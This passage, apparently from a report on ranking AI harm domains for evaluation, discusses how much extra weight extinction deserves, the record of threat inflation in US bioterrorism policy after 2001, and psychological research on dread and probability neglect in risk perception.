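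The results also provide little evidence about how large the multiplier should be. If the badness of near-extinction is proportional to its death toll, the gap between 80% and 100% of people dying is larger than the gap between 0% and 80% for anyone whose multiplier is above 1.6. Someone with a multiplier of 2 would therefore agree that extinction is uniquely bad, but would still rank A above C.

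In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's highest priority. But when another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to deserve first place. A 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probability by harm didn't change people's priorities.

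We can't infer a multiplier from these answers either. Even if each death counted once, a 5% chance of extinction would mean enough expected deaths to put extinction near the top of most lists. The participants may have doubted that anyone could reduce the risk by much, or they may have used some method other than expected harm.

### How many future people to count

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives matter as much as present ones, but objects to how longtermists count them. Preventing extinction this century saves the whole future only if humanity does not go extinct later. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, the risk of extinction would have to average less than about 2 in a million per century, but many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%.

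If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive for (1 − r)/r further centuries. That is four centuries when r is 20% and 99 when r is 1%. Thorstad also corrects for population, which demographers expect to peak this century and then fall. If women have an average of 1.66 children from then on, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even with no risk of extinction.

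Adding each estimate of future lives to the 8 billion people alive today gives a multiplier for the three-domain example:

| Assumption about the future | Future lives | Multiplier | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future lives don't count | 0 | 1 | 280 |
| 1 billion people, 20% risk per century | 4 billion | 1.5 | 320 |
| Birth rates stay low, no extinction risk | 20–30 billion | 3.5–4.75 | 480–580 |
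| 10 billion people, 20% risk per century | 40 billion | 6 | 680 |
| 10 billion people, 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 126 | About 10,000 |
| 1 billion people for a billion years, no risk | 10^16 | 1.25 million | 100 million |

Thorstad's corrections lower the multiplier from over a million to a level where A's 500 deaths matter again. Under the demographers' projection, A and C are almost tied.

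Preventing any one extinction is therefore less valuable in a more dangerous world, because something else will probably end humanity soon afterwards. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a similar effect in an economic model, where a society more likely to go extinct values the distant future less and so has a weaker incentive to prevent extinction. This may explain why societies spend too little on prevention, but it doesn't justify spending less.

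Thorstad also recalculates Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate that spending $250 billion to reduce biological extinction risk by 1% would cost between 13 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved. If the spending reduces the risk only this century, and the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $250 and $3.1 million, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 1% per century, the cost is between $13 and $150,000, so biosecurity can still beat the charities under the most favourable assumptions.

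Longtermists can reply that the risk may be high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level, which is called the time of perils hypothesis. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* defends work to prevent extinction and cites an estimate of 10^52 future lives. The hypothesis can support a large multiplier even if it is unlikely. A 1% chance that humanity becomes safe and reaches Bostrom's 10^16 lives is worth 10^14 lives in expectation, or about 12,500 times extinction's death toll.

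This reply has some force, because constant risk is a strong assumption too. At 20% per century, humanity would have only about a 1% chance of surviving another 2,000 years. Projecting today's birth rates that far ahead is also questionable, and Thorstad's population estimates leave out digital minds, which might multiply much faster than people. Thorstad has good grounds for rejecting a multiplier in the millions as a conservative default, but the corrections don't establish that the right number is small.

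### Whether people who never exist lose anything

Some philosophers would reject all these head counts. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is not worse for people who never come into existence, so it counts only as 8 billion deaths, the multiplier is 1, and A ranks above C. Unlike Thorstad's corrections, this objection applies however many people the future could contain.

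Parfit identified the main difficulty with the strict view, on which a choice is bad only if it is worse for someone. Large policies affect who meets whom and when people have children, so they change who exists later. If a government chose a policy that left people badly off in 200 years, those people could not complain that it had harmed them, because they would not have existed without it. The choice wouldn't be worse for anyone, so the strict view implies that it wouldn't be bad, which is hard to believe.

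More moderate person-affecting views give future people some weight, but less than people who already exist. With the 1 trillion future lives in the table, counting each as 1% of a present life gives a multiplier of 2.25, and counting each as 10% gives 13.5. C passes A at 10% but not at 1%, so an evaluator who accepts a moderate view still has to choose a weight.

The public seems unsure as well. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was near the midpoint of the scale.

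### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Multipliers in the millions are open to the charge of fanaticism, which in decision theory means letting a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh any ordinary good, however certain. If extinction costs 10^16 lives, A's 500 certain deaths a year count the same as a 1 in 20 trillion yearly chance of extinction. Anyone who could describe a way for bad health advice to have that chance of ending humanity would double A's score, so the ranking would depend on probabilities that nobody can check.

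Defenders reply that it is hard to say when to stop accepting worse odds for higher stakes. Given a choice between saving 500 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 5,000, many people would take the gamble, since it saves 2,500 people on average. Each further trade again halves the chance of success and multiplies the number of lives by ten. After 49 trades, the chance of success is about 1 in 560 trillion, and the number of lives at stake is about half the 10^52 that some longtermists cite. Anyone who would rather save the original 500 than take this final gamble has to refuse at least one of the trades that led to it, although each one improves the average result fivefold.

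If the evaluator avoids this problem by ignoring chances below some threshold, the result depends on how they divide the risks. With a threshold of 1 in 500 million a year, C's 1 in 100 million chance of extinction counts. If the evaluator splits C into ten equally likely kinds of pandemic, each has a 1 in a billion chance and none counts, although the total danger hasn't changed.

Fanaticism's defenders have the stronger theoretical argument, at least in showing that every alternative has a drawback. But an evaluator has a more practical reason to resist fanaticism. When someone actually estimates a probability at 1 in 20 trillion, the number is mostly a guess about their own errors, so a ranking based on such estimates would measure how freely people had speculated about each domain.

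### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments can justify spending on prevention without a large multiplier for extinction. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate a 17% chance that a nuclear war, pandemic or AI disaster will kill at least 5 billion people over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

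They propose measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety, which would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume these measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if future generations counted for nothing.

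The weakest number is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley support mainly by arguing that it would be easy to achieve. The measures would break even at about 0.06 points. If the risk over the decade were ten times lower, at 0.185%, a 0.1-point reduction would remove more than half of it. The roughly 5% proportional reduction they assume would then be worth only $65 billion. Their own best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which leaves more room for error.

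Shulman and Thornley also argue that the longtermist case "overshoots". A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would have to accept extreme costs, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk. Most voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley think policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and further spending achieves much less.

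The analysis is about whether prevention is worth the money, but an evaluator with one week needs to know what to test first. If each death counts once, A still ranks ahead of C in the example, even if testing both would easily pay for itself.

### Catastrophes that build up slowly

Domain C reaches extinction through one enormous event, which matches Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

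Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

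One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from Covid-19, so the example is better evidence that shocks spread than that they cause permanent collapse. Another objection is that nobody could predict the effects of so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is a reason to monitor these systems for warning signs, and accepts that the idea still needs testing in simulations. The scenario is a thought experiment without an assigned probability.

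Even so, the distinction matters for a ranking, because it gives weight to domains such as manipulation and fraud that have no dramatic worst case of their own. Suppose that domain B's long power-grid collapse, which has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, would lead to permanent global collapse 1 time in a million, and that widespread AI manipulation doubles this to 2 in a million. If permanent collapse is as bad as extinction, manipulation adds the equivalent of 8 expected deaths a year when each death counts once, and 10 million with a multiplier of 1.25 million. A large multiplier therefore favours any domain that raises the chance of permanent collapse even slightly, not only those with spectacular disasters, and this includes domains where the link is very hard to measure.

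Evaluators also need to avoid counting the same collapse several times. If a collapse requires manipulation, economic disruption and a cyberattack together, preventing any one of them would prevent the collapse. An evaluator choosing which domain to test next can therefore credit each one with the full benefit, but adding the three benefits together would triple the true total.

Kasirzadeh recommends managing decisive risks through central control of advanced AI development, and accumulative risks through a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data. Testing has to change as well. Testers can find out within a week whether a new model writes persuasive propaganda, but measuring the propaganda's effect on public trust takes years of observation outside the laboratory.

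### Ranking when the ethics is unsettled

An evaluator who can't decide between these views might average them, weighting each by how likely it seems to be right. This gives almost all the influence to the view with the largest number. Someone who is 99% sure that the multiplier is 1, and sees a 1% chance that it is 1.25 million, gets an average of about 12,500.

Capping the multiplier prevents this. With a cap of 10, C scores at most 1,000 in the example, which can put it ahead of A, but a large enough ordinary harm could still outrank it. Any cap is partly arbitrary, but the evaluator can base it on what people would pay. Shulman and Thornley suggest counting citizens' willingness to pay for moral goals, and calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion for projects that mainly protect future generations. If people would pay three times as much to prevent an extinction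 death as any other death, the multiplier would be 3, which leaves A just ahead of C. Surveys of what people would pay would have to remind everyone of the same facts about the future, since a few sentences of reminder doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

The evaluator can also publish the ranking with and without a multiplier. In the example, the order is A, C, B when the multiplier is below 3.75 and C, A, B when it is above. Readers can disagree about whether extinction is ten times or a million times worse than its death toll, since C ranks first either way. But they need to see the assumption that 1 in 1,000 pandemics would end in extinction, because changing it to 1 in 10,000 raises the threshold from 3.75 to 37.5.

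## Checking for threat inflation: the record after 2001

Nobody has seen an AI-assisted pandemic or human extinction, so an evaluator who gives them a lot of weight relies on other people's descriptions, which may be exaggerated. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more likely than the evidence supports. The best-documented case is American policy after 2001 on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological). Officials often ranked these threats by their worst case, and enough time has passed to compare their fears with what happened.

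### The one percent doctrine

On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people. Within weeks, somebody began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) write that American intelligence thought there might be as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later said that any security expert would have predicted "dozens and dozens" of similar attacks.

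In November 2001, the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a book and read from it on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda make a nuclear bomb, the government had to respond as if it were "a certainty".

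Expected harm would also have justified a strong response. By one estimate, a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station in New York would cause $5 trillion in losses, so a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $50 billion. ABC News' *Who's Counting* points out that a chance below 1% sometimes justifies action. But treating the explosion as certain raises the expected loss a hundredfold, to $5 trillion, and removes any reason to find out whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

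The doctrine also ranks the worst case last in the three-domain example, which is strange for a rule that sounds like worst-case thinking. The cyberattack (B) has a 5% chance, so the doctrine treats it as certain, and its 2,000 deaths put it ahead of the 500 from bad health advice (A). The pandemic (C) is the worst case, but its chance of 1 in 100,000 is far below the 1% threshold, so it still counts as 200 expected deaths and comes last.

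Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of Suskind's book, points out that the administration didn't treat every 1% threat as a certainty, which no government has the resources to do. Officials still had to choose among the threats, and the doctrine included no method for choosing.

### Biodefence spending and the 2008 forecast

US federal spending on biodefence rose from $1.3 billion in the 2001 fiscal year to $5.0 billion in 2002 and $9.5 billion in 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). The 2005 figure included $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines. Spending then settled at between $6 billion and $7 billion a year. Less than 2% of the money went on preventing states and terrorists from getting biological weapons.

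The government spent most of this before it had studied the threat in any detail. The foreword to Leitenberg (2005), *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, a monograph published by the US Army War College, says that the government spent nearly $30 billion "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis". Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons researcher at the University of Maryland, compares this with spending on influenza, which killed about 36,000 Americans a year. The 2006 budget gave $1.76 billion for biodefence research to the National Institutes of Health, which planned to spend $120 million on influenza.

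In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had set up, said in *World at Risk* (2008) that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". The commission had interviewed more than 250 officials and experts, and thought a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one. The forecast drew more attention and criticism than the commission's recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reported that several experts at a counterterrorism conference doubted that the risk was so high.

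By the end of 2013, no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon or killed large numbers of people with a biological one. But it is hard to say whether the forecast was wrong, because its supporters can argue that the world did act, and because its wording is vague about what counts as an attack. In April 2013, for example, somebody posted letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator, and nobody was hurt.

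Even a forecast that clearly failed would prove little, because events with a 55% chance fail to happen 45% of the time. A longer period is more informative. A 50% chance over five years is about 13% a year, and at that rate the chance of no attack by the end of 2025 would have been only about 9%. The commission's estimate was therefore probably too high, unless prevention greatly reduced the risk.

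### What the 2006 risk assessment multiplied

The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks, finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by a form of expected harm. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as choosing a pathogen, obtaining it and selecting a target. For each scenario, the model multiplied these probabilities and the predicted consequences together. It then added up the scenarios to get a total for each agent.

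A National Research Council committee reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment in 2008 and unanimously judged it unsuitable for managing risk. Five of its members explain why in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). The assessment was falsely precise, because its models of how diseases spread needed inputs that nobody had measured, even for anthrax. More fundamentally, it treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes or equipment failures, although terrorists look for weaknesses and choose the attack that best serves their aims.

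Parnell and colleagues illustrate this with September 11. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using planes, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weak because a model that adds up all the possible plots can still give a large total, even if each plot is unlikely. The objection itself is stronger, because attackers can change their plans in response to new information, including information about the defences.

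Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how a ranking of likely attacks can fail when terrorists respond to the defender's beliefs. If terrorists avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, they make the ranking wrong. If they instead pick whatever the defender thinks would be most likely to succeed, the ranking is accurate only because they followed it, and a random list would have been just as accurate.

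Rankings can mislead even when the defender keeps them secret. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, terrorists can attack one of two port cities, A and B. An attack has a 30% chance of success at A and a 60% chance at B. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either city. A standard analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends protecting B heavily.

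But suppose the terrorists can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that they learn it would fail and switch to A. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, which is 60% of 900,000. Protecting both saves 576,000, which is 72% of 800,000, because it saves lives in the 60% of cases where they attack B and also in the 12% where they switch to A and succeed.

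AI evaluators face this problem in any domain with an attacker. If they test only whether a model helps with contagious viruses, an attacker can ask about anthrax instead. Attackers are less likely to switch between domains, since a pandemic wouldn't help a fraudster make money. Bad health advice involves no attacker, so ordinary probabilities work well there.

The department sometimes added scores when it should have multiplied them. Mueller and Stewart describe a method that gave potential targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would attack could score 80 out of 100, while one that terrorists were certain to attack would score only 70 if it had 50 points for vulnerability and consequences.

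### Mueller and Stewart's break-even method

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, avoid estimating the probability of an attack. They calculate how many attacks there would have to be, without any security measures, for the spending to pay for itself:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

By their estimate, yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by $75 billion after 2001. They assume that the extra money removed half the risk, and that older measures and a more watchful public removed another 45%. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 cost about $500 million, including lost business. For attacks of that size, the break-even number is $75 billion ÷ ($500 million × 0.5) = 300 a year, or almost one a day. The same calculation for other attacks gives these results:

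| Size of attack | Loss | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States in the 12 years after September 11. These terrorists killed 19 people, 16 of them with guns. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase in spending was probably too large. They judge the FBI more favorably. Its $3 billion counterterrorism budget would pay for itself if it removed 90% of the risk and there would otherwise be one attack like September 11 every 60 years.

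The conclusion is convincing for bombs and guns, but the last row of the table leaves room for disagreement. Anyone who thinks that, without security measures, New York would face more than a 3% yearly chance of a nuclear attack can justify the whole $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart think that chance is very small. Their method can't show that they are right, but it lets people debate whether the probability exceeds 3%, which is easier than debating its exact value. An evaluator asks the same kind of question when deciding whether C's chance is above 1 in 40,000.

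### Leitenberg's case that officials overstated the threat

Leitenberg's 2005 monograph says that the risk of bioterrorism had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated", a judgment that the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) called a much-needed antidote. Leitenberg's later chapter, *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, reports that al-Qaeda tried to develop anthrax in Afghanistan from 1997, but that neither it nor the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ever obtained a strain that causes disease. The anthrax letters were far more sophisticated, but in 2008 the FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them. They therefore showed the capability of a trained insider rather than that of a terrorist group.

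Leitenberg argues that officials confused vulnerability, the damage an attack would do, with threat, which also depends on who would carry it out and whether they could. In 2008, a senior Homeland Security official illustrated "the current biological threat environment" by describing the effects of an attack on a city like Providence, Rhode Island, which gives no information about any actual attacker. The following year, the commission repeated a projection that one or two kilograms of anthrax from a crop-dusting plane could kill more Americans than died in the Second World War (over 450,000). Leitenberg thinks the toll would more likely be in the hundreds, and adds that no known terrorist group could make the dry anthrax powder.

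Leitenberg also believes that the warnings increased the danger. In a 1999 message, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The new funding also multiplied the number of insiders who could misuse pathogens. Before 2001, perhaps several hundred American scientists worked with the most dangerous pathogens, but by August 2008 the government had authorised 14,797 to do so.

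There is strong evidence that the threat was exaggerated, but weaker evidence that this was deliberate. Leitenberg points to researchers, contractors and officials who gained from the spending, but people can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. He also compares the five Americans killed by bioterrorism with the hundreds of thousands who die each year from cancer and tobacco. That comparison is a poor guide to a risk whose expected harm may come mostly from an event that hasn't happened yet.

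Leitenberg rejects the National Research Council's advice to model an intelligent attacker, because doing so would give terrorists abilities that none of them had. His criticism of the 2006 assessment conflicts with that of Parnell and colleagues, who thought it understated the danger. The two criticisms are compatible if we assume that terrorists choose cleverly, but only among attacks they can carry out.

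### Replies to the charge of inflation

Defenders of the policy can answer that a decade without an attack is weak evidence about the chance of a rare event. Twelve years without an attack rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 22%. If the yearly chance were 1%, 12 years would pass without an attack 89% of the time. In 2005, Senator Bill Frist called an attack inevitable and predicted one within ten years. The record is good evidence against such predictions, but almost none against an estimate of 1% a year.

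Prevention may also explain why the attacks did not come. Leitenberg's own history partly supports this, since al-Qaeda's anthrax project ended when allied troops overran its facilities in December 2001, but that was a result of the war in Afghanistan, not of biodefence spending. Mueller and Stewart doubt that security measures deterred many other terrorists, because there were few plots even in the months before the new measures took effect. They also doubt that the government secretly stopped many large attacks. Dana Priest, a Washington Post reporter, asked officials for examples, even in general terms, and got none.

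Another reply is that September 11 was a tail event, so the lack of large attacks before it would have been falsely reassuring. Clauset and Woodard's finding that such an attack was not extremely unlikely supports this. Mueller and Stewart respond that some people might consider September 11 an aberration, since it killed seven times as many people as any other terrorist attack. The heavy tail of terrorism deaths justifies planning for another attack on that scale, but it is weak evidence about biological weapons, because nearly all the attacks in the data used bombs and guns.

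The best defence of the spending is that much of it was useful against natural diseases. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, count $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence from 2001 to 2014, including the amount budgeted for 2014. About 82% went to programmes that also had other goals, such as preparing hospitals for emergencies. One of these programmes, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, later helped pay for Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine.

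Leitenberg, by contrast, says that a very large share of the money did nothing for general public health. The two accounts differ partly because Sell and Watson count a programme's whole budget as serving several goals if it had any purpose beyond biodefence. Any wider benefits make the spending look better, but they don't make the ranking more accurate. A government that had ranked natural pandemics first would probably have spent more than $120 million on influenza research.

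### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some arguments about AI closely resemble those after 2001. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that a 5% chance of the worst loss of control would be enough to act on. This resembles Cheney's doctrine, although they ask governments to make the risk a priority, not to treat it as certain. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that forecasts of AI catastrophe are guesswork, much as Leitenberg complained about the 2006 assessment. Developers' capability thresholds have the same weakness as a vulnerability assessment, since they often leave out who would attack.

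The comparison is weaker on ability, because Leitenberg's case depends on terrorists' lack of scientific skill, which AI might supply. Evaluators can also measure how much skill AI adds, whereas nobody could run a controlled trial of al-Qaeda's laboratory skills in 2001. Hong and colleagues ran a controlled trial of novices using AI and found no significant gain from the models of 2025. But models improve within months, so a reassuring result goes out of date much faster than an assessment of a terrorist group did.

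False alarms also do less harm in testing than in national policy. An evaluator who wrongly ranks C first loses a week that could have gone to A or B. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefence, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq partly because of a false claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Threat inflation matters more when governments use an evaluator's ranking to justify bans or large budgets.

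### Signs that someone has inflated a threat

Even a real threat can be inflated, so the following signs are reasons to trust an estimate less and ask for better evidence, not to drop the domain.

One sign of threat inflation is a scenario that gives a death toll but not the steps leading to it. The crop-duster projection went from a quantity of anthrax to hundreds of thousands of deaths without explaining how terrorists would make the powder. Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted pandemics is easier to check because it gives a separate number for each of six steps, so a critic can say which one is wrong.

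Evaluators should also check whether an estimate treats capability as evidence of intent. If a chatbot gives testers a recipe for anthrax, the test demonstrates a capability but doesn't measure how many people would use it. Officials often made the opposite mistake after 2001, when they cited al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons as if it showed that the group could make them. Evaluators should estimate separately how many people would try and how many could succeed.

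Forecasts that nobody scores are another warning sign. Forecasters should state what would count as the event, by when, and how likely it is, so that people can check the forecast later. Parry and colleagues' forecasters made such forecasts about the laboratory trial, so its result could show that they had overestimated novices with AI. The MIT survey's forecasts run to late 2030, but scoring them will require agreement on whether $100 billion in fraud losses is a catastrophe.

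Finally, the evaluator should check whether the budgets of the people making an estimate depend on it. The terrorism expert Bruce Hoffman said that bioterrorism became a "cash cow" after 2001. In AI, safety groups and government institutes may attract more money if a danger looks large. Developers have mixed incentives, since a frightening ability can make a model look impressive but can also lead to regulation.

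A financial interest doesn't make a warning false. In 2005, officials at the World Health Organization, whose work also depends on public money, called an influenza pandemic almost inevitable. One came in 2009, but it killed far fewer than the 7.5 million people one group of experts had forecast. The evaluator can test for bias from financial interest by asking people with nothing to gain to estimate the same steps separately, and checking where the estimates differ.

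## Checking for the pull of dread

People with nothing to gain from a threat can still overrate it because it frightens them. An engineered plague is more frightening than a wrong dose of medicine, even if wrong doses kill more people in an average year. Psychologists have studied this kind of fear since the 1970s. Their results can help an evaluator tell whether dread has shaped a ranking, but researchers disagree about whether it should.

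### How psychologists measured perceived risk

In 1969, Starr used records of deaths and benefits to infer which risks society accepts. Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) questioned people directly. In their approach, called the psychometric paradigm, people give numerical ratings to many different hazards, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

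*Rating the Risks* describes a study in which members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic group), members of a business club, students and a group of experts compared 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky. These are some of the ranks, from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*:

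| Hazard | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' scores followed annual deaths so closely that they seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths, while the public's scores followed deaths only moderately. Across all 30 hazards, the rank correlation between the League members and the experts is about 0.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Laypeople who were asked for annual deaths gave figures fairly close to the technical estimates, so ignorance doesn't explain all of the gap.

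### Dread and unknown risk

Participants also rated each hazard on characteristics such as how voluntary, familiar and controllable it was. Many of these ratings were correlated. For instance, people tended to rate voluntary hazards as controllable and well known too. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scales behind many ratings, and found two main factors. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, describes them as "dread risk", which combines fear, catastrophic potential and an unfair split of risks and benefits, and "unknown risk", which covers new hazards that people can't observe and whose harm is delayed.

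Nuclear reactors and DNA technology scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Nerve gas and dams scored high only on dread, antibiotics and microwave ovens only on unknown risk, and bicycles on neither.

Dread was the better predictor of what people wanted done. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The following correlations with perceived risk, from 95 laypeople, compare average ratings across the 30 hazards:

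| Rating | Correlation with perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Desire to reduce the risk | 0.81 |
| Likelihood that a mishap would be fatal | 0.71 |
| Dread | 0.68 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 |
| How well science understands it | 0.24 |
| Voluntariness | −0.05 |

People most wanted action against the hazards they saw as riskiest, which were the dreaded and lethal ones. Perceived risk correlated only moderately with actual deaths, so death rates were probably a weaker guide to the demand for regulation too.

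These figures explain why some hazards seem riskier than others much better than they explain why people disagree about the same hazard. When Slovic and colleagues looked at one hazard at a time, the correlation between how much people dreaded it and how risky they thought it was averaged only 0.19. They attribute the low correlation partly to careless answers and to hazards that everyone saw in much the same way.

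### Neglecting the probability

A frightened person may also ignore how likely the harm is. Sunstein (2002) names this habit in *Probability Neglect* and argues that strong emotions cause it.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which participants read a vivid description of the cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water and said how much they would pay to remove the risk. They offered the same amount even when the risk was ten times higher. In a second experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as a certain one. According to Reason's *Fear Factor*, students would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after an emotional account of cancer.

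In the three-domain example, a tenfold rise in the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic (domain C) moves it ahead of bad health advice (domain A) on expected harm. An evaluator who reacted like the participants in the arsenic experiment would put C in the same place at both probabilities. That evaluator might believe the list ranked domains by expected harm when it was much closer to a worst-case ranking.

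People might give different probabilities the same price because small probabilities are hard to price, whether or not fear is involved. Rottenstreich and Hsee tested this in 2001 by comparing a possible electric shock with a less emotional loss. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* draws on such experiments to suggest that dread can make people ignore, or at least give less weight to, large differences in probability. Evaluators may be less affected than the participants were, because evaluators see the probabilities for several domains side by side.

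### Where AI harms fall on these scales

The hazards from the 1970s suggest how AI domains would score on dread and unknown risk. DNA technology, the closest to domain C, scored high on both. Antibiotics and contraceptives, which like domain A involve medical decisions by individuals, scored high only on unknown risk. Loss of control has no counterpart on the old list, but it is new, potentially catastrophic and, by definition, uncontrollable. If the old pattern holds, the public will probably see pandemics and loss of control as riskier than bad health advice, whatever the death tolls.

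However, people don't always rank the most dreaded risks highest. The Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey gave preventing extinction a lower priority than everyday problems such as healthcare, even though few outcomes are more dreadful. But they were ranking society's priorities, and someone can think a risk is terrible without thinking that the government should deal with it first.

Recent surveys of AI risks mostly measure worry, which mixes dread with a belief that harm is likely. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI from 1 to 7. The ratings were consistent enough to combine into one scale, with a reliability score (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of questions. People who worry about one AI harm therefore tend to worry about the others, and part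 of each rating reflects general unease about AI.

This unease may extend beyond AI. Earlier studies found that people who feel threatened by one technology often feel threatened by others, which the psychometric paradigm explains by shared features such as novelty and dread. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) builds on this work. It uses a national Pew Research Center survey to group American adults by how they see AI's risks and benefits, then compares the groups' attitudes to driving safety.

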